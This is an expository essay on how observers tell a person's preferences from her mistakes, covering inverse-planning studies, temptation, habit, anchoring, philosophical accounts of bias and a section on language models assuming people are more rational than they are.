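*U*(*a*) is how good the action is by the person's own standards, and the sum is over every action she could have taken. The choice sensitivity *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and as it grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

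Suppose a woman walks past café A and goes into café B. She prefers one café to the other by 2 units, and her choice sensitivity is 1. If she prefers B, she goes there with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or about 0.88. If she prefers A and knows it is there, she goes into B only by a lapse, with probability 0.12. If she would prefer A but doesn't know it exists, she always goes into B. The table shows the starting probability of each possibility and the remaining calculations.

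| Who she might be | Before | Chance of going to B | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers B | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.396 | 0.72 |
| Prefers A and knows about it | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.054 | 0.10 |
| Prefers A but does not know about it | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.18 |

An observer who had never thought of ignorance, and split their starting probability evenly between the other two rows, would be 88 per cent sure that the woman prefers B. An observer who also considers ignorance is only 72 per cent sure. Most of the remaining probability is on the possibility that the woman would like A but hasn't heard of it, in which case someone could help her just by telling her about it.

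Further visits to B quickly rule out the possibility that the woman likes A and knows about it, but not that she likes A and is ignorant of it. If she goes to B five days running, the probability that she is ignorant of A rises from 0.18 to 0.30, and after twenty days it is 0.74. Most people would not reason this way about a regular customer. The probability rises because the sensitivity is fixed at 1, so even someone who prefers B would be expected to go to A about twice in twenty days if she knew about it. An observer who could revise the sensitivity would conclude that the woman likes B and chooses carefully.

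The formula also contains a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle. Sensitivity and preference enter only as a product, so a mild preference pursued carefully can predict the same behaviour as a strong one pursued carelessly. The prediction also stays the same if both change sign. A woman who prefers A but tends to choose what she likes less (*β* = −1) goes to B with probability 0.88, the same as the sensible person who prefers B. Researchers exclude this possibility by requiring *β* to be positive, which is a mathematical form of the principle of charity.

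Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested the method in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. People watched an animation of a figure moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. When it stopped partway, they rated how likely the figure was to be heading for each goal. Their ratings correlated above 0.95 (1 is a perfect match) with those of the best inverse-planning model, which allowed the figure to change its goal on the way. A model with a single fixed goal did worse because it had to treat every change of direction as noise. When a figure doubled back, people seem to have readily inferred that it had a new goal, so they did not have to assume it had made a mistake.

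### Ignorance and false belief

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum took into account what a person does not know. Their animations show a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spaces for food trucks, one hidden behind a building. Three trucks come to the campus, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The student can see the Korean truck, but he walks past it, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck and comes back to the Korean one.

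Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought a Mexican truck might be there, even though none appears in the animation. They can infer this from his willingness to walk. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at once, and if he had liked Lebanese best, he would have stayed when he found it. The model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.90 for his wants and 0.76 for his beliefs. A version that assumed he always knew which trucks had come reached only 0.67 for wants. People therefore seem to work out wants and beliefs together, and get the wants wrong if they ignore the beliefs.

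*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) compares ignorance with other explanations for a person's choices. Its map shows a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. In one episode, a man sets off along the shortest route to the café, reaches the further doughnut branch on the way, and goes in. In another, he takes a longer route to the café that avoids that branch and passes the noodle shop, which is closed. The researchers asked 31 people to explain the first episode and 40 to explain the second, without telling them anything about the man's tastes or what he knew.

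To explain why he went to the further doughnut branch, some people wrote that he had not known about the nearer one, others that he preferred the further one, and others that he could not resist the doughnuts when he passed it. To explain why he took the long way round, some wrote that he had been hoping for noodles. In both episodes, people gave false beliefs and preferences as explanations more often than temptation, and the researchers' model gave the same ranking.

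### Temptation and weak will

The model ranked temptation lower because temptation explains the doughnuts only if the man's tastes fall within a narrow range. Evans and colleagues represent weak will by *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* is the strength of the discounting. A reward's discounted value therefore rises steeply as it gets close. In an invented example, *k* is 1, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café is worth 10. At the start, the doughnuts are three steps away and the café is five, so the doughnuts count for 6/4 = 1.5 and the café for 10/6 ≈ 1.67, and he sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the café is two steps away, so the doughnuts count for 6 and the café for 10/3 ≈ 3.3, and he goes in.

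If the café were worth less than 9, he would have gone for doughnuts from the start, and if it were worth more than 18, he would have kept walking. A false belief could explain what he did without the café's value having to fall within this range, so it is the safer guess when observers have seen only one episode.

Evans and colleagues distinguish a *naive* planner, who does not foresee that he will give in to temptation, from a *sophisticated* one, who does. If the shortest route goes past a doughnut shop, the naive planner takes it and gives in, while the sophisticated planner goes the long way round to avoid being tempted.

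People do see temptation when they have more information. In another experiment, 120 people first watched two episodes suggesting that the man liked the café best, and learned that he knew the area. They then rated four explanations of one of his odd journeys. The highest-rated explanation was that he had been tempted when he stopped for doughnuts, and that he had avoided temptation when he took the long way round. Wanting variety, simply liking doughnuts and liking walks were rated lower.

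In a third experiment, 50 people saw the man eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, by the long way round. Of these, 54 per cent said that he preferred the café, and the model's probability for that preference was 0.59. Nearly everyone would have said doughnuts if people judged preference only by counting visits, so the result suggests that they consider more than that. It is only weak evidence that most people would infer a preference for the café, because the split was close to even.

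Observers who call the man weak-willed are adding a judgement of their own to what he did. The plan to eat at the café and the decision to eat doughnuts were both his, and he made each by weighing what he cared about at the time. Observers who say he gave in are assuming that he really wanted what he preferred from a distance, and that his preference at the doorway was a distortion. Evans and colleagues make the same assumption when they define his preferences as the values before discounting. Another observer could say instead that he had cared too much about his diet, and that the smell of doughnuts corrected this.

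### Habit

Habits are harder to explain if observers assume that people act sensibly, because a person acting out of habit may know that there is a better option. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) asked whether people allow for this. They told participants about a man starting a new job, whose colleague has warned him that his office doorknob works if he turns it clockwise but jams if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants then predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise).

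If his knobs at home turned clockwise, the average prediction was 83. If they turned anticlockwise, it was 41, so people thought he was slightly more likely than not to get it wrong despite the warning. In a further version, participants given the anticlockwise story answered 33 if he was rushing to a meeting and 64 if he hesitated first. They also expected more errors when his mind was on something else. Psychologists find that real people fall back on habits in roughly the same conditions.

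When participants heard that a man on his first day at work had jammed his office door and trapped a co-worker inside, their explanations depended on which way the doorknobs in his home turned. If they turned anticlockwise, 32 out of 41 participants put the mistake down to habit. If they turned clockwise, 27 called it an accident and five thought he had meant to trap the co-worker. Average blame was 48 out of 100 when habit could explain what he did and 69 when it could not. The mistake was easy to diagnose because participants could safely assume that a man on his first day wants to get into his office.

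Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a commuter who took the shortest route home either twice or eight times, and then opened a shortcut. Only 6 per cent of those who had seen two trips expected him to stick to his old route, compared with 14 per cent of those who had seen eight. He did stick to it, and the researchers asked the participants why. Habit or routine appeared in 43 per cent of explanations after two trips and 57 per cent after eight.

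The researchers point out that the commuter may have grown fond of his old route, in which case he made no mistake. They tried to rule this out by asking another group directly how strong his habit would be after a given number of days. The group's estimates of how likely he was to miss the shortcut rose with the number of days but levelled off at around one half, even after 100 days. When the researchers asked a third group without mentioning habit, the number of days made no reliable difference. People know about habits and take them into account when the situation suggests it, as one involving a doorknob does, but they mostly expect someone walking or driving to follow a plan.

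### Short-sighted plans, slips and wrong targets

Noisy rationality allows only one kind of mistake, in which a person works out the value of every option perfectly but occasionally picks a worse one. This is rather unrealistic. Someone who locks herself out, for example, has usually planned only as far as the front door and not thought about her keys.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) includes three kinds of error in its model of an agent. The agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or take an action it didn't intend. An observer can often tell these apart by how long the error lasts. If a woman takes one step outside and turns back for her keys, she probably took the step by mistake, but if she gets to the bus stop before turning back, she probably forgot to plan for them.

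In their first experiment, 18 people (after exclusions) watched a figure trying to reach one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. In one animation, the figure picks up a key, uses it on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, and gets stuck at the second because it didn't collect the other keys first. People realised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never get there. The noisy-rationality model rated the red gem less likely at that moment, because a perfect planner who wanted it would have fetched more keys. It rated the yellow gem most likely, as the only one still within reach. Across all 16 animations, the model with planning errors and slips had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements, higher than any alternative.

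In the second experiment, 27 people watched animations of a figure stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one animation, the blocks spelled "paer". People took this for a misspelt "pear", whereas the noisy-rationality model rated "reap" more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from there. The model with all three kinds of error correlated 0.86 with people's judgements. But simpler models did slightly better on slips in both experiments, and the noisy-rationality model did well enough on planning errors that took only one or two moves to undo.

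Alanqary and colleagues also asked people whether they had noticed a mistake. Nobody reported one when there was none. When the figure did make a mistake, 81 per cent noticed it in the gem puzzle and 70 per cent in the word puzzle, but they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. Their judgements of the figure's goals were still good throughout, so observers can apparently allow for an error without being able to say what it was. That may be one reason why Armstrong found such judgements effortless, and it limits what we can learn by asking people how they make them.

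Many of these errors can also be seen as sensible. Ho and Griffiths describe a theory called *resource rationality*, in which people make good use of limited time and attention, and biases are partly a by-product. Planning three steps ahead is a reasonable policy for someone with other things to do, even if it occasionally leaves her stuck outside. An observer who thinks this way can judge the policy reasonable and still call the outcome a mistake.

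### Unusual ways of moving

In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger proposed that observers compare a person's movement with how that person usually moves, rather than with the most efficient path. For example, someone who always swaggers covers more ground than necessary, but a friend who knows this doesn't look for a purpose in each sideways step. Participants quickly learned an agent's quirks and discounted them when inferring its goal. When describing extra movements in their own words, they were more likely to attribute a purpose to movements that were inefficient for that particular agent. How inefficient the path was in absolute terms mattered less.

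This suggests a rough rule for spotting both errors and unusual wants. An observer learns what is normal for a person and looks for a reason only when that person departs from it. A drawback is that the observer stops noticing errors the person makes all the time, because they become part of what is normal for that person.

### Whether observers expect too much good sense

The commuter experiment hints that people overestimate how much others plan. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened up. Their own participants, after watching eight repetitions, thought the commuter was unlikely to take the old route. But navigating a virtual maze differs from commuting, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether people attribute habits too rarely, because they did not measure how commuters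 behave.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer indirect evidence on this question. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict the choices people had made between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They compared the predictions with the rule of taking whichever gamble pays more on average. People's choices correlated 0.48 with the rule. When the model GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices, it gave less rational answers, which were closer to the choices people had made.

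"Rational" here means only choosing the option that pays the most on average. Giles, in the example from Kőszegi and Rabin, values a payment by its square root, so he prefers a certain $16 to a coin toss for $36 or nothing. The toss pays $18 on average, so his choice counts as irrational, even though it is the one that best serves his wants. Some of the gap between people's choices and the rule may therefore reflect a taste for safety. Liu and colleagues established that the models predicted people would choose by average winnings more consistently than they do.

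They then compared how the models and people infer preferences, using an experiment from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). Participants saw 47 choices between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one sweet, X. For example, choosing X alone over a bundle of two other sweets suggests a strong liking, while taking X when nothing else is on offer suggests very little. People's rankings correlated 0.98 with an inverse-planning model's. When the items were electric shocks, which are harder to reason about, the correlation with the better of two such models was 0.93. GPT-4o's rankings correlated 0.97 with people's for the sweets and 0.87 for the shocks.

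Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's expectation that others will act rationally, and that this may be why the models' imitations of people seem convincing. They acknowledge that nobody asked people to predict choices in the same gambles. They cite Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), whose *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* found that people expect others to be cautious or daring in the same situations as themselves, but less so. The models err in the same direction, but more strongly. The experiment with sweets also gave participants no sign that anyone was misinformed, tempted or in a hurry. It shows that people assume good sense when they have no reason to do otherwise, which is compatible with their readiness to see errors in the cases of the jammed door and the locked gem.

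Later studies of language models have mostly found the same. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction, such as two thirds, of the average. With two thirds, a player who expects the others to average 50 picks 33, a player who expects them to reason like that picks 22, and perfect reasoners all pick 0. The models played as if they expected more sophisticated opponents than human players do. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, this made them play too cleverly to win. Yet none of the five identified that with only two players the lower number always wins, so 0 cannot lose. In an earlier two-player experiment, only 10 per cent of students chose 0.

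*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares models with participants in experiments on ordering stock and forecasting demand. On average, the models came closer to the best decisions than people did. But when demand was unstable, both reacted too little to new figures, the models even less than people.

One possible cause is the training stage that rewards a model for answers human judges approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares how well models predict people's decisions in four families of games before and after this stage. It argues that the training shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave, which improves them where behaviour is simple but worsens them where players bluff and retaliate. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that models that reason at length come close to people's judgements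 of how a game will turn out, but that it was hard to get GPT-5 to imitate a novice.

Charity can also lead a model to infer a preference where there is none. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT-4o was told that people had taken 28 units of one imaginary currency over 26 of another. The obvious explanation is that 28 is more than 26, but in every query the model inferred that people preferred the first currency. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

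### Which errors the observer must already know about

All the models of human observers described above select from explanations that the researchers wrote beforehand. The table shows the explanations that two of the teams supplied.

| Error | How the researchers described it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The person assigns her own probability to each shop being open | Evans and colleagues |
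| Weak will | Distant rewards shrink by 1/(1 + *kd*), and the person either foresees this or does not | Evans and colleagues |
| Short-sighted plan | The agent searches a limited number of steps ahead, guided by a rule of thumb that can ignore locked doors | Alanqary and colleagues |
| Wrong target | The agent sometimes aims for a scrambled version of the right word | Alanqary and colleagues |
| Slip | The agent occasionally makes a random move | Alanqary and colleagues |

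Given such a list, an observer can use someone's behaviour to infer which error she probably made, how strong a temptation was, or how far ahead she was planning. But the behaviour cannot reveal a kind of error that is missing from the list. The model from Evans and colleagues cannot attribute the man's usual route to habit, because habit is not among its options. It can only explain his behaviour by a preference, a false belief, temptation or noise. Alanqary and colleagues leave open which other kinds of error people understand, and how they consider so many possibilities so quickly.

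The researchers also supplied the possible goals, which were sensible ones. They did not ask, for example, whether the figure in the maze might enjoy getting stuck at locked doors. Participants ruled out such goals without being told to, which is why the models fit their judgements so well, but it means that the experiments started with most of the strange explanations already excluded.

Adding anchoring to the list would not be enough to settle the case of the student and the keyboard, because the two accounts of her predict the same bids. The likelihood in Bayes' rule is therefore the same for both, and an observer who began at 99 to 1 in favour of a bias will still be at 99 to 1 after a thousand bids.

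## How people decide which influences should not affect a choice

Observers who begin at 99 to 1 in favour of a bias must have got those odds from something other than the student's bids. Armstrong suggests in *Normative assumptions* that the odds come from a view about what matters. He thinks people mostly call a choice irrational when something irrelevant has changed it. If someone chooses differently in two situations that seem to observers the same in every way that counts, they conclude that something went wrong. He suggests that much of what people mean by rationality is logic plus a theory of which situations are functionally identical.

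Two onlookers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the student made an error. If one thinks the digits don't matter, they will expect the student to bid the same for the keyboard whatever the digits are, and will call any difference an error. Someone who thought the digits mattered would see each number as a different situation with its own suitable bid.

### The chocolate cases

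In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong tests the proposal on pairs of chocolate sales that differ in one detail, where the buyer pays more in one sale than in the other. The detail is a random number she has just considered in the first pair, whether the seller is normally polite or very rude in the second, and whether the chocolate is delicious or disgusting in the third. He expects almost everyone to call the effect of the number a bias, and almost nobody to call the effect of taste one. He expects people to disagree about the seller's rudeness, which does not change the chocolate but might still be a good reason to pay him less.

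*Normative assumptions* also describes a version with an audience, in which the seller insults or compliments the buyer, who knows that the whole exchange, including her decision, will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong considers it perfectly rational for her price to depend on the seller's behaviour in this case, and places the private insult somewhere between this case and anchoring. The last column of the table suggests how an onlooker could defend the buyer.

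| What differs between the two sales | Armstrong's verdict on the difference in price | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| A random number heard beforehand | Bias | None, unless she took the number as a hint |
| The seller's manners, in private | Debatable | She does not want to reward rudeness |
| The seller's manners, broadcast to the world | Rational | She also has a reputation to protect |
| The taste of the chocolate | Preference | She will enjoy one batch more |

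An insult that is broadcast is a less useful case than a private one because it gives the buyer a practical reason to offer less. If she pays full price to someone who has just insulted her in public, others may think they can insult her too. An onlooker can defend her lower offer on those grounds without assuming she cares about the insult itself. If the insult is private, she may miss out on chocolates she would have enjoyed by offering less, and the onlooker has to defend her offer by saying that being treated decently matters to her.

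In *Anchoring vs taste*, a person offers £3 for a chocolate bar after a wheel lands on £100, and £1 after it lands on £0.01. He also offers £3 after a film scene reveals that the bar contains nuts, and £1 after the scene reveals that it doesn't. The offers are the same in both cases, so prices alone can't distinguish the two influences. Armstrong wants to call the effect of the wheel anchoring and the effect of the nuts taste, but to do so he has to make assumptions about how the person mentally represents the situation. Onlookers can't observe that representation, so they presumably rely on knowing that nuts, unlike the wheel, change what the bar is like to eat.

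### Large concerns and quirks

An insult seems to matter more than a number, Armstrong argues, because people understand themselves and others through stories, in which a person has a few large and complicated concerns, such as shame, joy or honour, instead of many small ones. An insulted buyer's low offer fits easily into a story about pride, but the digits don't fit into any story, because the classroom was calm and formal and the number had nothing to do with anything deep about the students. The students seem to want only the goods, so onlookers conclude that anything else that moves the price must be a bias.

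Armstrong thinks that when someone has a small, isolated preference, people treat it as a quirk or a compulsion and feel that the person could lose it and still be much the same.

This explains the insult better than it explains the nuts. A liking for nuts in chocolate is a very isolated preference with no obvious connection to pride or honour, yet nobody calls it a mistake. Armstrong could reply that the enjoyment of food is one of the large concerns. But then the list of large concerns has to include every pleasure that people already accept, and it no longer explains why they accept those pleasures but not the pleasure of naming a price near 80.

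Unlike the simple idea of relevance, the suggestion predicts that the same influence should look more like a want once it belongs to a larger story. Suppose a woman offers £88 for a vase because her family has always thought eights lucky. A number has affected her price too, but onlookers might see a custom, or at worst a superstition, and hesitate to call it a lapse of judgement. The suggestion also predicts that onlookers with different stories will disagree. Armstrong remarks that honour used to be a more popular idea than it is now. If a man paid double elsewhere to avoid buying from someone who insulted his father, neighbours who prize honour would think him sensible, but others might think him merely resentful.

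All of these predictions rest on intuition. Armstrong writes that he is confident about the effect of rudeness without running the experiment. He also admits that his account of stories is vague and lacks references, and that somebody else could use it to tell a different story about the same behaviour. No onlookers were asked to judge the bidders in the anchoring studies. To test the predictions directly, researchers could describe each sale to people who had never heard of the debate and ask whether the buyer had made a mistake. They could also vary how well the influence fitted a familiar story, as with the vase.

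### Why consistency rules do not settle it

The same problem arises with rules of consistency, even though they don't mention what anyone should care about. The best known is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. People can't apply even this rule without deciding which options are the same.

Armstrong prefers cereal to curry on most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch. If the times are left out, these preferences contradict each other. This doesn't trouble people, because they think the time of day and appetite are good reasons to eat different things. If he preferred cereal whenever the clock showed an even number of minutes, they would wonder what was wrong with him. The logic is the same in both cases, so the different reactions come from people's views about which influences should matter.

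A determined defender can make any set of choices consistent in this way. Suppose a man chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. This is a cycle, which transitivity forbids. Now write (apple, banana) for "an apple when I could have had a banana", and so on, with ≻ meaning "is preferred to". His choices become

(apple, banana) ≻ (banana, apple),
(banana, cherry) ≻ (cherry, banana),
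(cherry, apple) ≻ (apple, cherry).

Each of the six options appears only once, so his choices no longer form a cycle. A reward function that gives 1 to the options on the left and 0 to those on the right fits all his choices. Transitivity can rule out a pattern of choices only if an apple counts as the same option whatever the alternative was.

The standard reply is that someone with cyclic preferences can be caught in a *money pump*, a series of trades that drains his money. Suppose he starts with a cherry. He pays 10p to exchange it for a banana, 10p more to exchange the banana for an apple, and 10p more to exchange the apple for a cherry. He now has what he started with, is 30p poorer, and would be willing to make the same trades again. Those who give this reply think that surely nobody wants to lose money this way.

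A reader who commented on *Normative assumptions* pointed out that the man might enjoy making these exchanges, in which case he has spent 30p on three of them and nobody has cheated him. Someone who goes to the cinema every week also comes home with less money and no goods, and an observer who did not know that people enjoy films might think the cinema was exploiting her. By the same reasoning, a person who loved being anchored could sensibly pay for it. The reader concluded that the argument also needs the claim that trading in circles is not the sort of thing people care about. That claim has to come from psychology, because it does not follow from logic or from the trades themselves.

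The money pump is still a good argument against a man who says he cares only about fruit and money, but only if we believe him. In that case, his trades lose him money and gain him nothing he values.

### Bias as a broken symmetry

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that bias "involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in *AI biases as asymmetries*, 2025). The word "systematic" excludes random error, so a referee who gets calls wrong at random is incompetent but not biased. Kelly adds that in typical cases the norm is a *symmetry*, a requirement to treat like cases alike. A college violates such a norm if it rejects some applicants because of their race while admitting others who are equally qualified.

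A coin that lands heads too often also breaks a symmetry, but people don't criticize the coin for it. Kelly therefore gives "bias" a second sense that implies no criticism. He relies on this sense to defend his account from counterexamples, but Berker (2025) argues against it in *Comments on Kelly*.

Kelly's account and Armstrong's agree about the student, who treats high and low digits differently in a predictable direction even though they are like cases. Both accounts also share a difficulty, because we can't tell which symmetries someone ought to respect until we have decided which differences matter. Kelly requires the cases to be alike in whatever respect is relevant in the context. *Bias*, a critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that a college isn't biased just because it treats more qualified applicants differently from less qualified ones.

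*AI biases as asymmetries* leaves that decision out of its definition of bias. It counts any violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard as a bias, whether or not anything is wrong with it. Because it also describes preferences as asymmetries, a liking for milk chocolate over dark would be a harmless bias. The paper therefore needs a separate test for harmful biases, and proposes that they represent something inaccurately, treat people unfairly or depart from a sound procedure. The student's bid isn't unfair to anyone. To call it inaccurate, we would have to know what the keyboard is worth to her, and to call the procedure unsound, we would have to assume that the digits should play no part in it.

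The reviewer's main objection is that some systematic departures from a norm are not biases. The reviewer considers people mistaken but not biased if they regularly make the same error in long division, or regularly reason that if rain makes the street wet, and the street is wet, it must have rained. The same applies to a referee who consistently misunderstands one rule and applies it wrongly to both teams equally often. Kelly replies that he is sharpening a useful concept, which may differ from ordinary usage at the margins, but the reviewer does not think errors in logic are marginal.

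The reviewer seems right about ordinary usage, and similar examples show a limit of Armstrong's proposal. A student who misunderstands the buying procedure might always bid $10 less than a product is worth to her, whatever her digits are. She is making a mistake, but no irrelevant influence is changing her bid from one occasion to the next. Looking for irrelevant influences is therefore a good way to find anchoring and favouritism but a poor way to find constant errors, which an onlooker can spot only by knowing what the right answer would have been.

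### "Rational" and "reasonable"

People may also disagree about what is relevant because they use different standards of good judgement. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) found in *Folk standards of sound judgment* that people distinguish being rational from being reasonable. When 239 online workers wrote down words for each kind of person, they tended to describe rational people as logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people as honest, kind and fair.

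Researchers studied the nouns that typically follow "rational" and "reasonable" in a large collection of online news. They classified 33 per cent of the nouns that follow "rational" as being about individuals or abstractions, compared with 6 per cent of those that follow "reasonable". They classified 4 per cent of the "rational" nouns as being about circumstances or relations with other people, compared with 40 per cent of the "reasonable" ones. Phrases like "reasonable decision" were 3.84 times as likely as phrases like "rational decision" to follow "a", while the "rational" phrases were 1.41 times as likely to follow "the". This suggests that writers tend to think of one rational answer and several reasonable ones.

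Participants expected reasonable people to behave differently from rational people. In the Dictator Game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has to accept it. Participants expected a reasonable person to give between 7 and 20 per cent more than a rational person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Participants predicted that a reasonable person would cooperate in 303 of 387 responses, but that a rational person would in only 190. They also expected rational people to take 12 per cent more from a shared pool than reasonable people.

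Reminding people of reasonableness or rationality also had a small effect on their own choices. Among 1,116 people playing the Dictator Game, those who first recalled a time they acted reasonably offered $4.28 on average, and those who first recalled acting rationally offered $3.96.

Grossmann and colleagues found a similar distinction in Pakistan, among bank employees, street merchants and villagers who live mostly by barter. Overall, participants expected reasonable people to give more than rational people. The difference was clear among the merchants and villagers but too small to be statistically reliable among the bank employees, and it tended to be smaller among more educated participants. *Metajudgment*, a review of research on what people in different societies consider good judgement, also treats this distinction as one of the main ones.

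These results could explain why Armstrong expects an argument about the rude seller. Someone thinking about what is rational would ask only whether the chocolate is worth the price, whereas someone thinking about what is reasonable would also consider how the seller behaved. But one of the experiments suggests that the distinction is less sharp. In it, a player cooperated in the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma while the other player defected. Participants thought it both more rational and more reasonable for her to defect in the second round than to cooperate again, though they did not think it was kind. How someone has treated you can therefore count as a good reason even by the standard of rationality, at least when it helps predict how that person will treat you next.

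If "rational" means choosing well given one's own wants, a player who wants a fair division and gives away $5 is rational. The participants were not using the word this way. People who expect a rational player to keep more seem to assume that she wants money. A survey that asks whether a choice was "irrational" may therefore measure whether people consider it unselfish or emotional, rather than whether they think the person made a mistake. Asking whether the person made a mistake, or whether she got what she wanted, would avoid some of this confusion.

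### Whether anchoring is a sensible way to save effort

Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that anchoring may be resource-rational, meaning that it makes good use of limited time and attention. They start from a standard explanation, in which people begin with a number, the anchor, and adjust it towards a better answer, but stop too soon. Lieder and colleagues ask whether people do stop too soon, since each further adjustment takes time and improves the answer less than the one before.

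A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a woman's starting number is 32 units away from the best answer she could reach, and each adjustment halves the distance. Every unit of error costs her 1 point, and every adjustment costs her 3 points' worth of time. After *n* adjustments, her total cost is

32/2<sup>*n*</sup> + 3*n*,

which is 14 after two adjustments, 13 after three and 14 after four. She should stop after three, when she is still 4 units away from the best answer, on the side where she started. If each adjustment cost her 6 points, she should stop after two and be 8 units away. Her answers would be biased towards the anchor in both cases, but more thinking would leave her worse off.

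In the researchers' model, a person adjusts an estimate in random steps, keeping or rejecting each one depending on how plausible the new number seems. The model reproduces ten findings about anchoring, including that paying people for accuracy helps more when they know which way to adjust. The best-fitting settings varied considerably between experiments, which makes the match somewhat less impressive.

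Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the idea by asking people to predict when a commuter's bus would leave. The participants had seen the timetable and examples of earlier departures. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. Among the 24 people who understood the task, predictions leaned towards a delay of about 7.5 minutes, which the researchers took to be the participants' anchor. On average, participants moved 50.7 per cent of the way from this anchor to the correct answer when time was not penalised, but only 31.0 per cent when it was. They moved 31.6 per cent of the way when errors were not penalised and 50.1 per cent when they were.

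In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the anchor by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time. The 43 people whose answers they analysed predicted an average delay of 12.06 minutes when the question gave a late time and 10.03 minutes when it gave an early one. Charging people for time again reduced adjustment, from 37.2 to 28.2 per cent, and charging them for errors increased it. The paper's text and results table give different figures for the increase.

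The experiments support the claim that people adjust less when the penalty for taking time to think is high, but they are weaker evidence that people adjust by the best amount. When the first experiment penalised time heavily and errors not at all, participants had nothing to gain from adjusting but still moved about a fifth of the way. The researchers also tried only two levels of each penalty, so they could not tell whether people adjust gradually as the penalties change or just switch between a quick way of thinking and a slow one.

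The influence of the social security digits is harder to defend as rational, because even a sensible amount of adjustment from a badly chosen starting point leads to a poor answer. Lieder and colleagues say it is an open question whether people choose their anchors rationally, but they suggest several reasons why using a number already in mind might work well outside the laboratory. When someone asks whether a quantity is above or below a certain figure, the figure is usually a clue. The answer to the last question is often a good place to start on the next. Using a number already in mind also takes less effort than finding a new one. They cite some evidence that people ignore anchors that seem implausible or that concern a different kind of quantity. But a student who has just copied down her own digits knows where they came from, so she has less reason than most people to treat them as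 a clue.

Even if the account is correct, it does not make anchoring a preference. The woman in the example wants to be accurate and save time. Her reward function doesn't include the anchor, which is part of her planner, as it was in the first account of the student.

The experiments provide some evidence against a preference for answers near the anchor. People moved further from the anchor when errors were penalised more heavily, which fits both this preference and a wish to save effort. But they stayed closer to it when taking time was penalised more heavily, and someone who enjoyed giving nearby answers would have no obvious reason to do that. A defender would have to add that people enjoy nearby numbers more when they are in a hurry, which is another preference invented only to fit the data.

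The account changes how harshly we should judge the error. Lieder and colleagues write that anchoring may be a bias only in the statistical sense, since people's estimates lean one way even though they reason as they should. This fairly describes the habit of stopping early, if time is really worth what the model assumes, but it does not make the number relevant. Suppose a friend could do the remaining thinking for a woman without any effort on her part. If she had stopped only to save effort, she would be glad to replace her answer with the better one. She would have a reason to keep her own if she enjoyed being near the number.

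## How people sort their own choices into preferences and mistakes

People also sort their own choices, and they seem to have an advantage over onlookers because they know when they regret something. If the student with the digits 80 learned what had influenced her bid and regretted offering $50, most people would take her regret as good evidence of a mistake, though how good depends on what she regrets about it.

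### Regret about outcomes and regret about decisions

Suppose a woman accepts a bet on a fair coin that pays £30 for heads and costs £10 for tails, and it lands tails. She is sorry to lose £10, but she would take the same bet tomorrow. A man accepts a bet that pays £10 for heads and costs £30 for tails because he misread the terms, and the coin lands heads. He is pleased with the money but still thinks he was foolish to bet.

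The woman regrets an outcome, which shows only that she wants money. The man regrets a decision, so he is judging how he chose. Regret about an outcome is therefore evidence about a person's reward function, while regret about a decision is evidence about their planner. A remark like "I wish I hadn't bet" can express either kind of regret, so the listener has to work out which the speaker means.

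Armstrong has considered using regret as a normative assumption. An observer would assume that people who feel or express regret reveal something true about what they want. His example is about outcomes. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and she says she is happy whenever she gets the sword and unhappy whenever she gets the phone.

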